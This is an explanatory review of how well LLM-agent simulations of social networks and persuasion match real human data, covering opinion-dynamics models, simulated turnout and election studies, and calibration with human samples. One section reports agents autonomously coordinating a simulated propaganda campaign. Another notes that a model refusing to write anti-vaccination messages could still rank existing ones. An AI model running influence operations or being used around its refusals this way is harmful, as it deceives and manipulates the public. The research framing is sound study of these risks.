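Even a perfect match with real data doesn't show why the agents moved. Suppose four agents have stances of −0.8, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Under an influence rule, each agent moves halfway to the average of all accounts in every round. Under a prior rule, each agent ignores the others and moves halfway to 0, the model prior. The four stances average 0, so both rules give identical results in every round. If real users ended up with the same stances as the agents, both rules would fit perfectly.

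Now add a persuader whose stance stays at 1:

| Starting stance | After two rounds, no persuader, either rule | With persuader, influence rule | With persuader, prior rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| −0.4 | −0.10 | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The persuader raises the average stance to 0.19 under the influence rule but has no effect under the prior rule. A researcher who had validated the simulation on the platform when no campaign was running would not know which prediction to trust.

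LLM agents can converge even when they don't communicate. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. In a control, the agents answered the same questions each round but never wrote or read a statement. The standard deviation of the agents' stances, on a scale from −1 to 1, started at 0.47. For Claude Opus 5, it fell to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without, so the agents would have converged anyway. For GPT-4.1, it fell to 0.34 with discussion but rose to 0.60 without, so discussion did bring those agents' stances closer together.

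The personas also affect the result. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave Opus 5 strongly committed personas, the spread was 0.18 after discussion and 0.41 without it, and only 60% of the agents that had talked were still on their assigned side. The same model can therefore reach nearly the same final spread with or without influence from neighbouring agents.

Fitting a formula to the agents' stances doesn't settle the question either. A common choice is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which adds a pull back to each agent's starting opinion to DeGroot's averaging:

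$$x_i(t+1) = s_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-s_i)\,x_i(0)$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's susceptibility to others. At $s_i = 1$ the formula is DeGroot's, and at $s_i = 0$ the agent never changes its opinion. Of the formulas that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tried, this one best described Opus 5's first set of discussions in all five runs, but that set made almost no difference to the final spread of opinions.

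*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that agents running on Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 were consistent with both the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen formulas, while Mistral Large fitted poorly. A sharper test is to check whether any opinion moves outside the range of the starting opinions, which can't happen under either formula because both work by averaging. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found model families whose belief in the correct answer did leave that range, which rules out both formulas for them. Any simulator that records stances already has the data for this test.

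### Repeating the Facebook turnout experiment

The most ambitious comparison with a real experiment is a simulation of voter turnout. The original experiment, published by Bond, Fariss and colleagues in 2012, involved 61 million Facebook users on an election day. Some saw a reminder to vote, and others saw the reminder with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. The reminder alone had no detectable effect on turnout, but the version with pictures raised it among the people who saw it and their friends.

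Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, rebuilt this with 20,000 agents. They drew each agent's age, education, job and other details from US census data and placed the agents at random in a real Twitter follower network. Random placement can produce odd combinations, so a model then revised whom each agent followed and chose its interests and close friends. Claude Sonnet 4 gave each agent a political stance that included a voting habit, such as "Slight center-left, rarely votes".

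The agents ran on three sizes of GPT-4.1. Agents with more education and more demanding jobs used the full model, and the others used the Mini or Nano version. This assumes that a small model can stand in for a less politically sophisticated voter, which the study didn't test. A small model may also follow instructions less reliably, and that would look like a difference between social classes.

Each time an agent logged in, it saw up to five posts, chose which to like or answer, and rated its likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. In the treated conditions, a message appeared directly above the question about voting. The informational message was a slogan urging people to vote. The social message added the number of users likely to vote and listed up to six accounts the agent followed that planned to vote.

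Shirani and Bayati ran five versions of the campaign, each with five random seeds: no message, each of two messages shown to everyone, and each message introduced in stages. In the staged versions, 20% of agents saw the message in the first ten rounds, 40% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. They estimated the direct effect by comparing agents who had seen the message with agents who had not in the same staged run, and the full effect by comparing a run in which everyone saw it with a run in which nobody did.

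| | Facebook | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Informational message | No detectable effect | +1.2 points when everyone saw it |
| Social message, direct effect | +0.39 points | +3.9 points |
| Social message, full effect | Not given as a percentage | +5.6 points |
| Indirect effect for each unit of direct effect | 4.7 | 0.4 |

In the simulation, as in the Facebook experiment, the social message had a larger effect than the informational one. Nobody instructed the agents to respond more to the social message, so this result came from the model. It is modest evidence that the simulation behaves like a real network, because the social message contained the whole informational message and more, and GPT-4.1's training data probably included accounts of the Facebook experiment. The simulation was less consistent in reproducing the absence of an informational effect, because the estimate from the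 staged run was significant in two of the five seeds.

The simulated effect sizes are far from the real ones, with a direct effect ten times the Facebook figure. Shirani and Bayati note that their agents saw the message for 30 days instead of one and had no other demands on their attention. They also cite field experiments in which contacting voters raised turnout by 1–10%, but almost any result would fit a range that wide. A run that showed the message only on election day would be a fairer comparison.

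Spillovers in the simulation look too weak only relative to the direct effect. In absolute terms, the simulated indirect effect of 1.7 points is larger than Facebook's, where 280,000 indirect votes among 61 million users come to about 0.5 points. Facebook's ratio of 4.7 indirect votes to each direct vote is also shaky because it relies on an estimate of 60,000 direct votes. A direct effect of 0.39 points across 61 million users would be nearly 240,000 votes, which would lower the ratio to about 1.2.

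The 1.7 points may not all be spillover either. Shirani and Bayati calculated them by subtracting the direct effect from the full effect. But half of the treated agents in the staged run had the message for only the last ten rounds, while everyone in the full run had it for 30. The effect on voting intentions grew from about 1.5 points early in the campaign to about 4 near the end, so longer exposure could explain part of the 1.7 points. Comparing untreated agents in the staged run with agents in the run without messages would measure spillover more directly.

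The prompts also supplied some of the realistic behaviour:

- Agents favoured posts near the top of the feed and posts from accounts they followed, because the prompt told them to.
- They liked posts far more often than they replied, for the same reason.
- Their votes matched their stated intentions. Shirani and Bayati conclude that intentions are a reliable proxy for voting, but the election-day prompt reminded each agent of its voting habit and its latest rating just before asking whether it had voted.

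Intentions rose for most of the campaign and then fell sharply in the last few days, a pattern nobody built into the simulation. Shirani and Bayati suggest that the simulated voters may be settling their decisions, but they don't know whether real voters do the same or the simulator caused the drop.

### The 2022 Italian election

Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, based 100 agents on 19 million tweets by 618,089 accounts around Italy's 2022 general election. They inferred each user's coalition from the politicians the user retweeted, and gave the agents the same mix of coalitions, activity levels and toxicity as the real users.

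The agents discussed civil rights, immigration, nuclear energy and a state income for poor people for 21 simulated days. The researchers varied three things:

- the model (Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters or Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, both in versions without safety filters)
- the starting network (no connections, or everyone connected to everyone)
- the feed (recent and popular posts mostly from followed accounts, or random posts)

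That makes eight combinations, and each ran ten times.

The researchers compared replies in the simulation with those on Twitter by calculating the share of replies that each coalition's supporters sent to their own side. With the smaller model, the median correlation between the simulated and real shares was 0.85 under the default feed and 0.6 under the random one. But there were only four coalitions, and a correlation across four points has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. About 91% of the correlations were below that threshold.

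Some of the match may also come from the setup, because the researchers copied the coalition sizes from the data. Even agents that reply at random will answer the largest coalition most often, so its supporters will have the highest share of replies within their own side. A simulation with random replies would show how much of the 0.85 this explains.

Replies between coalitions are a harder test, with 12 pairs to compare, and the median correlations were only 0.17 to 0.4. The simulation matched toxicity even less well, with 97–98% of correlations not significant, although the prompts specified how hostile each agent should be. On Twitter, the four coalitions had fairly similar levels of internal hostility, while the simulation concentrated it in some of them.

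Composta and colleagues compared the agents' opinion changes with those predicted by the Friedkin–Johnsen model, run on the network the agents had formed, but not with real opinions. Each agent started with its coalition's official positions, not with a stance measured from a user's tweets. In both the simulation and the Friedkin–Johnsen model, opinions mostly drifted toward neutral. The results differed most on civil rights, where the agents of the centrist Third Pole moved to full approval and those of the other three coalitions didn't move. The Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted that those three coalitions, especially the Right, would move gradually toward neutral.

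The agents' opinions also changed in jumps, while the formula's changed smoothly. The jumps were unavoidable because the prompt allowed only five answers, from "strongly opposed" to "strongly supportive", though Composta and colleagues attribute them to language models' difficulty with fine-grained scoring. Agreement between the two methods doesn't show what Italian voters did in September 2022, because both are simulations.

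Changing the model, network or feed made little overall difference to the results. This could mean the results are robust, but it could also mean the starting positions determined nearly everything. Coalitions that began with the same position on a topic followed exactly the same path. Composta and colleagues conclude that such simulations are far from ready to make quantitative predictions about real interactions.

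### Coordination in a simulated influence campaign

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked whether persuader agents would organise themselves. Their main simulation had 50 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign operators, according to USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026). The other 40 represented ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles based on Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election.

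The operators had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. In the first condition, they knew only this goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they periodically discussed results and agreed on a strategy. Each condition ran ten times.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
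| Share of possible links between operators in use | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what operators reposted | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Reposts by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Average cascade size | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |

Telling agents who was on their team was enough to produce most of the increase in links and mutual reposting. A prompt line that names the other persuaders is therefore itself an experimental treatment, and two studies that differ only in that line may get different campaigns.

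Ordinary users' posts had a similarity of 0.61 to 0.64, well below the operators'. This comparison is less informative because the operators were all promoting the same candidate and hashtag, so their posts would have resembled one another without any coordination. The differences between the three conditions are better evidence, though some are small. The rise in similarity from 0.86 to 0.87 is statistically significant only because the test counted every pair of posts as a separate observation, when the study had ten runs per condition.

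Orlando and colleagues chose these measures because researchers use similar ones to detect real influence campaigns, which also show dense links, repeated messages and synchronised reposting. They did not calculate the measures on posts from a real campaign, so the resemblance is qualitative. They plan to use data from verified campaigns in later work. The simulation had no moderators to suspend accounts, and operators made up a far larger share of users than on a real platform. Orlando and colleagues therefore present the results as comparisons between conditions, not as estimates of real impact.

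Ordinary users reposted the campaign's operators more when the operators were better organised, but they didn't comment more, and the operators' audience became no more diverse. Users who adopted the hashtag needed about as much exposure as before. The study never probed anyone's stance, so it doesn't show whether the campaign persuaded users.

### Distortions that grow in a network

One known distortion is a drift toward agreement. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts are replaced. The question has no factual answer, so a pull toward the truth can't explain the results. In each exchange, one agent argued its case and the other accepted, rejected or ignored it. Accepting moved the listener one step toward the speaker on a seven-point scale, and rejecting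 moved it one step away.

The researchers varied the size of the two camps and the network's homophily, which here set how often agents were connected to their own camp. With Llama 3.2 3B, agents drifted toward agreeing that the ship was the same. When agents were connected mainly to the other camp, this happened even if only 10% had agreed at the start. Stronger homophily slowed the drift by keeping the camps apart.

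Agents running on Gemma 3 4B hardly changed their opinions in any network, so a researcher using Gemma would conclude that contact between camps has no effect, while one using Llama would conclude that it removes disagreement. But when Cau and colleagues told each listener how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, the Gemma agents began to change their opinions too, mostly when their neighbours already agreed with the speaker. A platform that displays like counts or polls could have a similar effect on its agents.

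The experiment used only the positive statement, that the ship is the same. The drift could therefore come from a real preference for that answer or from the tendency, measured by Brockers and colleagues, to agree with any statement. Cau and colleagues mention that in earlier work with the negative statement, the effect depended heavily on the model.

Agents may also respond too strongly to direct persuasion. Al Ali and colleagues ran 1,080 structured dialogues between agents with different personalities to see which rhetorical strategies worked on each personality. The broad patterns matched theory, but the agents' beliefs shifted more than people's do. The models were trained on text that describes the theory, so matching its patterns is easier than matching the size of human belief shifts. A simulation can rank strategies correctly and still greatly overstate a campaign's effect, as in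 the turnout study.

Behaviour can also spread differently in simulated networks than in real ones. A study by Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues, published in *npj Complexity* in November 2026, compared five language models with people from two earlier experiments. In one, 277 people had judged energy policies, and in the other, 284 had decided whether to switch to a messaging app. The choices included how many others supported the policy or already used the app. The models generally needed fewer examples from others than people did before they followed, according to Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026).

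A modest difference in this threshold can determine whether anything spreads. Suppose people stand in a circle, each connected to the two nearest people on either side. One of them adopts an app, so four people now see one of their four contacts using it. The app spreads around the whole circle if everyone adopts once 25% of their contacts have, but it stops with the first person if everyone waits for 50%.

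Feng and colleagues calculated how adoption would spread through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers as they replaced a growing share of the people with AI agents. Even a fairly small share of agents increased the final number of adopters. The calculations were based on answers to hypothetical choices, and no bots entered a real community. Messages in a simulated campaign may therefore travel further through agents than they would through people, even if the follower graph is real.

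*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction between models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or reverse their preferences. It also found that these effects don't grow in proportion to the number of agents, so a simulated network that matches real data with 50 agents needs to be tested again with 5,000.

In 2024, Ju and colleagues found that minor changes to a prompt's wording, or even its spacing, could alter how closely LLM agents followed a known model of social dynamics. Ye and colleagues' experiments with persona layouts show that newer models still have this problem. This sensitivity makes a match with real data weaker evidence, because a researcher who tries enough prompts will eventually find one that fits. Composta and colleagues used a single fixed prompt structure, so we don't know how much their correlations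 would change with a different one. In a fair test, researchers would settle on a prompt using one set of records, such as the first half of an election campaign, and then, without changing it, check the simulation against the second half.

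## Predicting real experiments and correcting simulated estimates with human data

Platform records rarely show what would have happened without a campaign, but a randomised experiment does, because its control group never sees the message. Researchers can therefore simulate an experiment already run on people and check whether the simulated treatment effect matches the real one.

The best evidence that this works comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They circulated a working paper in 2024, and *Nature* published the final version in July 2026, with Ashokkumar as first author. The paper covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, recording their plans before collecting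 data.

### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

Suppose one of these experiments had tested a message in favour of banning cars from city centres. A program gives GPT-4 the message, the survey question and a description of a respondent, and the model estimates that person's answer. The program does this for many respondents, then repeats it with the control text. If the simulated readers of the message average 58 out of 100 and the simulated control group averages 50, the predicted treatment effect is 8 points.

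Hewitt and colleagues calculated such a prediction for every effect in their archive and compared it with the real result. The correlation was 0.85 in the working paper, which used a slightly different version of the archive with 476 effects. The final version reports that GPT-4 was as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of the experiments, so the researchers looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted before that data ended. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the working paper and stayed high in the final version, so memory of published results can't explain the success. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) reports that the economist Eva Vivalt found language models surprisingly accurate at predicting randomised trials published in 2026. Recht is generally sceptical of simulated participants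 but accepts that the models are excellent at prediction, and sees the real dispute as whether their answers measure anything.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. The correlation between predicted and real effects was also lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many interventions side by side, usually on the same outcomes, so it is closer to a campaign's problem of choosing among messages than an archive of unrelated experiments is.

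### Why a high correlation can hide a large error

In this invented example, a simulation predicts the effects of five messages, in percentage points:

| Message | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 1.0 | 3 |
| C | 2.0 | 5 |
| D | 2.5 | 9 |
| E | 4.0 | 11 |

The simulation puts the messages in the right order, and the correlation is 0.97. But the simulated effects average 6 points and the real ones average 2. Correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line, regardless of how steep the line is or where it starts. For any positive $b$,

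$$\operatorname{corr}(a + bx,\; y) = \operatorname{corr}(x,\; y)$$

Doubling every simulated effect or adding 5 points to each would leave the correlation at 0.97. But with 5 points added, even a useless message would have a simulated effect of at least 5 points.

A ranking of messages is enough for a researcher who only wants to pick the most promising ones to test on people. It may also be enough for someone with harmful aims. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help identify the most effective ones in an existing set.

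The effect's size matters when the researcher plans that test, because the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A researcher who plans for a 4-point effect when the real one is 2 points will recruit only a quarter of the people they need.

A simulation can also get the order of effects wrong despite a correlation of 0.85, because that figure pools effects from many experiments. Suppose two messages in one experiment have real effects of 1 and 2 points, and two in another have real effects of 9 and 10. A simulation predicts 4 and 3 for the first pair, and 20 and 19 for the second. It ranks the weaker message higher in both experiments, yet the correlation across the four effects is 0.98, because it correctly predicts that the second experiment's topic moves people more. This may partly explain why the correlations in the megastudies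 are lower. Researchers who want to choose among messages should calculate the correlation within each experiment.

Researchers can add simulated participants at little cost until almost any difference is statistically significant, but the test then shows only that the model reacts to the message, not that people would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites Cui and colleagues' simulation of 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would provide almost no evidence about whether people respond.

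### Simulated readers who moved when people did not

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested attempts to make people behave more sustainably, especially by using less disposable plastic. It compared three groups: American adults, simulated participants built from those adults' traits, and synthetic participants with invented profiles. The paper reports 3,200 participants in total but 1,200 in each group, which would make 3,600.

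Participants read a fixed statement, chatted with a chatbot that adapted to them, or chatted with one that didn't. The chats lasted up to five rounds. In each format, the text used one of four strategies: inviting participants to imagine their future selves, appealing to their morals, suggesting concrete actions, or following whatever approach the model chose.

The simulated and synthetic participants changed their stance significantly, while the human participants barely changed theirs. The simulated participants, which were based on real people, came closer to the human pattern than the synthetic ones but still exaggerated the effects.

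The agents may have shifted partly because they tend to change their answers after reading anything. A neutral text would have revealed this, but the "control" condition was itself a persuasive statement, so no group read something irrelevant. The study is also a weak test of whether simulations can rank strategies, because each of its twelve combinations of format and strategy had only about 100 people. That is enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between two combinations, but not a smaller one.

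Feroz and Kunst (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Can AI Debias the News?*, using a language model to tone down opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal US news channel. In the first experiment, the model replaced emotive words with milder synonyms. The researchers showed 179 Republicans ten headlines, randomly choosing the original or edited version of each. The participants rated how trustworthy each headline was, whether it told the whole story, and how willing they were to consider its perspective.

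The edits had no effect on any of the three ratings given by human participants. But when six models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, played participants with the same demographic profiles, all six produced robust effects.

In the second experiment, the model reframed the issue instead of swapping words, and conservatives' ratings did rise. The simulated readers' responses mostly moved in the same direction, but significantly too far on some outcomes. Three of the six models simulating readers also predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframed headlines, but real liberals did not. All six predicted a stronger effect on people who identified strongly with their political group, but Feroz and Kunst found no such pattern in people. These errors would have led a researcher using the simulation to target the wrong readers.

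### What might reconcile the findings

Simulations can rank effects correctly and still get their sizes wrong, which explains some of the conflict. A high correlation is therefore not evidence of accurate sizes. Hewitt and colleagues also found inflated effects, so Doudkin and colleagues' result is not surprising.

A simulation that only doubled real effects would predict zero for a message with no effect, so doubling can't be the whole explanation. Suppose instead that a simulation predicts twice the real effect plus 3 points. It would predict 11 points for a message with a real effect of 4, and 3 points for a message with no effect. Its predictions would correlate perfectly with the results in an archive that mixes strong and weak treatments, but in a study where nothing works, it would still predict a 3-point effect for every treatment.

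Pohl and colleagues matched agents with individual people and found that the agents tended to make frequent small shifts. This tendency could explain those extra points in Doudkin and colleagues' study. It fits the headline study less well, because every participant in that study rated both original and edited headlines, so a general tendency to give higher ratings would have cancelled out. The simulated readers must have responded to differences in wording that people ignored.

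The wide range of effect sizes in the archive also raises the correlation. If real effects range from 0 to 15 points, a model can do well by telling strong treatments from weak ones. But the same prediction errors can make its ranking of a campaign's messages unrelated to the real one when their effects all fall between 1 and 2 points.

The kind of experiment may also affect how well a simulation predicts the result. Many survey experiments change a short text and ask for a judgement straight away, whereas a persuader often wants people to abandon a position or habit they already have. This could explain why the simulation wrongly predicted that chatbots would change people's plastic use. But Feroz and Kunst also used short texts and immediate ratings, and six models still got the first experiment wrong, so a survey format alone doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

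### Matching opinions without matching effects

Many researchers validate a simulation by checking that its agents hold the same opinions as people, which is weak evidence that it estimates persuasive effects correctly. Suppose support for a policy averages 50 in the human control group and 52 among people who read a message, an effect of 2 points. A simulation that gives 51 and 59 nearly matches the control group but estimates the effect at 8 points. Another that gives 30 and 32 gets the effect exactly right, even though it underestimates support for the policy by 20 points.

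In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on data from 59,508 people in 62 countries. The original experiment tested 11 ways of changing climate beliefs, support for climate policy and environmental action. Li and Ji gave three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) each person's demographic and economic details and had them predict all three outcomes.

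The models described attitudes reasonably well, with average errors on belief and policy support ranging from under 1 point to about 9 on 100-point scales. But their estimates of treatment effects were wrong by about 9 points, averaged over the three outcomes, compared with 4.3 for ordinary linear regression. Regression had the advantage of learning from human responses, but its lower error indicates that more accurate estimates were possible.

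Li and Ji then tried two improved prompts, one of which added examples of similar respondents. With GPT-4o-mini, this prompt raised the correlation between the simulated and real rankings of countries from about 0.39 to 0.65. But with Claude, the same kind of prompt raised the error in predicted effects on action from 8.4 points to 44.2. A researcher who checked only the match with people's opinions could have chosen this prompt and made the predicted effects far worse.

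The other prompt instructed the model to reason step by step through a person's values, beliefs and norms. It reduced the average error in effects by 34% to 43%, depending on the model, but it also made the link between attitudes and actions too strong. Among people, the correlation between environmental action and belief in climate change was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. A simulated campaign with this fault would overstate how often changes of stance lead to votes or donations.

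Errors also varied by persuasion technique. GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effect on belief by about 10 points for exercises in which people imagined a situation, such as their own future. The overestimate was about 8 points for arguments and 3 for messages about social norms. A simulation could therefore rank imagination exercises above social-norm messages just because it overestimates the effect of the exercises more.

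Researchers also could not use the match with opinions to decide which countries' simulated effects to trust. Only 3 of the 10 countries with the smallest errors on individual answers were also among the 10 with the smallest errors on effects. The two lists of the 10 countries with the largest errors had only 1 country in common. Lists picked at random would share 1.6 countries on average. Larger and newer models may make smaller errors, but researchers will still have to measure the two kinds of error separately.

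A more ambitious remedy is to train models on past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained open models on them. Their best model, built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, matched the distribution of answers in new studies better than it did before this training. The improvement is given as 26% in one version of the paper's abstract and 36% in another. When the model had been trained on some conditions of a study, the improvement on the remaining conditions was 71%.

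These figures measure how closely the model's answers match people's answers, so the problem that Li and Ji identified applies here. In the example with averages of 50 and 52, a model that learned the control group's answers and repeated them for every message would match people very closely, but it would predict that no message has any effect. Much of the 71% improvement may come from learning the typical answers in a study. To learn whether training helps a persuasion study, researchers need to compare the predicted and real effects of messages that the model has never seen.

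### Repairing the simulation or correcting its estimate

Researchers use better prompts and extra training to try to make simulated people more like real ones. Hullman and colleagues call this the heuristic approach. Researchers improve a simulation until it matches some human data, then use it in a related setting where they have none. They may check whether simulated and real effects have the same direction, whether the distributions match, or whether judges can tell simulated answers from real ones.

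Hullman and colleagues consider a match with past human data enough to justify using a simulation for exploration, such as spotting a confusing question or choosing which hypotheses to test on people. They reject it as a basis for confirmatory research, which tests a stated hypothesis, because a match on past data cannot guarantee that the simulation has no systematic error on the new question. For example, a simulation that matched people's responses to ten messages about transport might still be wrong about an eleventh, or about messages on immigration.

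The alternative is statistical calibration, in which the researcher measures the simulation's error on a sample of people and subtracts it from the simulated estimate. The result is valid even if the simulated participants imitate people poorly, as long as the researcher collects the human sample properly.

### The correction, step by step

The idea starts from a simple identity. The effect on people equals the simulated effect plus the gap between the human and simulated effects. The researcher estimates the simulated effect on many profiles, which costs little, and the gap on a smaller group in which every person has a matching agent:

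$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_S^{N} + \left(\hat\tau_H^{n} - \hat\tau_S^{n}\right)$$

Here $\hat\tau_S^{N}$ is the simulated effect on the $N$ profiles without human answers. In the paired group of $n$ people, $\hat\tau_H^{n}$ is the effect on the people and $\hat\tau_S^{n}$ is the effect on their agents.

In this invented example, a researcher draws 1,000 people at random from a survey panel. Half read a campaign post and half read a post about gardening, and then all of them rate a candidate from 0 to 100. A model simulates each participant reading the post they were given, as well as 20,000 other panel members, half reading each post.

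| Group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 20,000 simulated panel members | 6.0 |
| 1,000 people | 2.1 |
| The agents matched with those 1,000 people | 5.8 |

The corrected estimate is 6.0 + (2.1 − 5.8) = 2.3 points.

The correction works because both simulated effects estimate the same quantity, and one is added while the other is subtracted. Any systematic exaggeration therefore cancels on average, which leaves the effect on people. In 2.1 + (6.0 − 5.8), the simulation raises the human estimate by 0.2 points because the 1,000 agents moved slightly less than the 20,000. This difference suggests that chance made the smaller group a little harder to persuade than the whole panel.

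This correction has three requirements. The people in the paired group must be a random sample of the population that the larger set of profiles represents. The researcher must use the same model, version and prompt for both sets of agents. The researcher must also settle the prompt before seeing the human answers, because tuning it on the paired group would make the gap between simulated and human answers smaller there than elsewhere.

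### When simulation saves nothing

The corrected estimate is useful only if it is more precise than the human data alone. Let $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviations of the human and simulated ratings within each condition, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between a person's rating and their agent's. With half of each group in each condition, the variance is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau) = \frac{4\sigma_S^2}{N} + \frac{4\left(\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_S^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_S\right)}{n}$$

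Adding simulated participants shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends on the number of real people. An estimate from the human data alone has a variance of $4\sigma_H^2/n$. Even with unlimited simulation, the corrected estimate has a lower variance only if $\rho$ is greater than $\sigma_S/(2\sigma_H)$, which is 0.5 when people and agents vary equally.

Below that point, the simulation adds more noise than it removes. The researcher can limit the damage by giving it a weight $\lambda$:

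$$\hat\tau_\lambda = \hat\tau_H^{n} + \lambda\left(\hat\tau_S^{N} - \hat\tau_S^{n}\right), \qquad \lambda = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_S}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}$$

With this weight, the variance is $(4\sigma_H^2/n)\left(1 - \rho^2 N/(N+n)\right)$. If the simulation is worthless, $\rho$ is 0, and the formula ignores it.

If both standard deviations in the example are 25 points, the human data alone have a standard error of 1.58 points, and the table gives the standard error after correction.

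| Correlation between person and agent | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| 0.2 | 2.03 | 1.55 |
| 0 | 2.26 | 1.58 |

The human data alone give a 95% confidence interval of −1.0 to 5.2 points, which is inconclusive because it includes zero. At a correlation of 0.8, the simple correction narrows the interval to about 0.2 to 4.4, which is fairly convincing evidence of an effect. At a correlation of 0.2, even the weighted version hardly narrows it.

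A simulation can replace at most a fraction $\rho^2$ of the participants. This limit is 25% at a correlation of 0.5 and 4% at a correlation of 0.2, and a 4% saving may not cover the cost of building the simulation.

The correction depends on this $\rho$, which measures how well an agent predicts one particular person's answer. It is easy to confuse with the 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported, which is a correlation across the average effects of different treatments. Predicting one person's answer is much harder than predicting those averages, as the paired experiments on individual readers showed.

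A simulation can also add little once people's starting stances are known. Suppose ratings before and after the post have a correlation of 0.85. Adjusting for the starting rating alone lowers the standard error in the example from 1.58 to about 0.83. If the agents' answers have a correlation of 0.2 with the remaining variation in the final ratings, adding those answers lowers the standard error only to 0.82.

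Researchers can miss this because they usually put the starting stance in the agent's prompt. An agent that only repeated its starting stance would have a correlation of 0.85 with the person's final answer and would look like an excellent simulator, but it would add no information beyond what one extra survey question would provide. A fair test therefore measures whether the simulation improves precision after researchers adjust for everything they already know about the participants.

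Several groups have adapted this approach to randomised experiments. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, study using AI predictions only to reduce variance. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) developed a way to add language models' predictions to the analysis of a randomised trial, and they call the value of such predictions an open question. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive a family of estimators for experiments in which all participants have predicted answers but only some have human answers. Under the right design, these estimators are unbiased even in small samples. Some use a different weight in each condition, which helps when a model predicts the control group's answers better than the answers of people who read a message. van Loon and Kanopka's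 software also helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

### From one message to a whole network

The correction in the example applies to one post, one population and one outcome. The gap of −3.7 points between people and agents may be different for a second post. Li and Ji's results suggest that it often will be, since the overestimate varied so much between techniques.

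A researcher with 200 posts could test a random 20 on people and use the results to correct the simulated average effect of all 200. The corrected average would be sound, but subtracting the same 3.7 points from each untested post's estimate would not make those individual estimates reliable. A campaign that cares about its best five posts has to test those five on people. The corrected estimate also applies only to the outcome measured in people. If they rate a candidate right after reading a post, the estimate is of that rating and not of any later effect in the field.

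A network raises a harder problem because agents affect one another. In the first round, a researcher can give a person and their agent the same feed. By the second round, the agent's feed contains posts that other agents wrote in response to the first round. Real people would have written different posts and followed different accounts, so the researcher can no longer compare the person and the agent under the same conditions.

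Researchers can use human data to correct a single step of a simulation. They can save some feeds from the middle of a run, show them to people, and measure how differently people and agents react. This corrects the estimated reaction to those feeds but not the final result of the run, because small errors at each step can compound. Suppose each agent that receives a message passes it on to an average of 1.2 new agents, while each person would pass it on to an average of 0.8 new people. At the tenth step, one initial post would reach an average of about 6 new agents in the simulation but only about 0.1 new people in the human network, so the message would spread among agents but die out among people.

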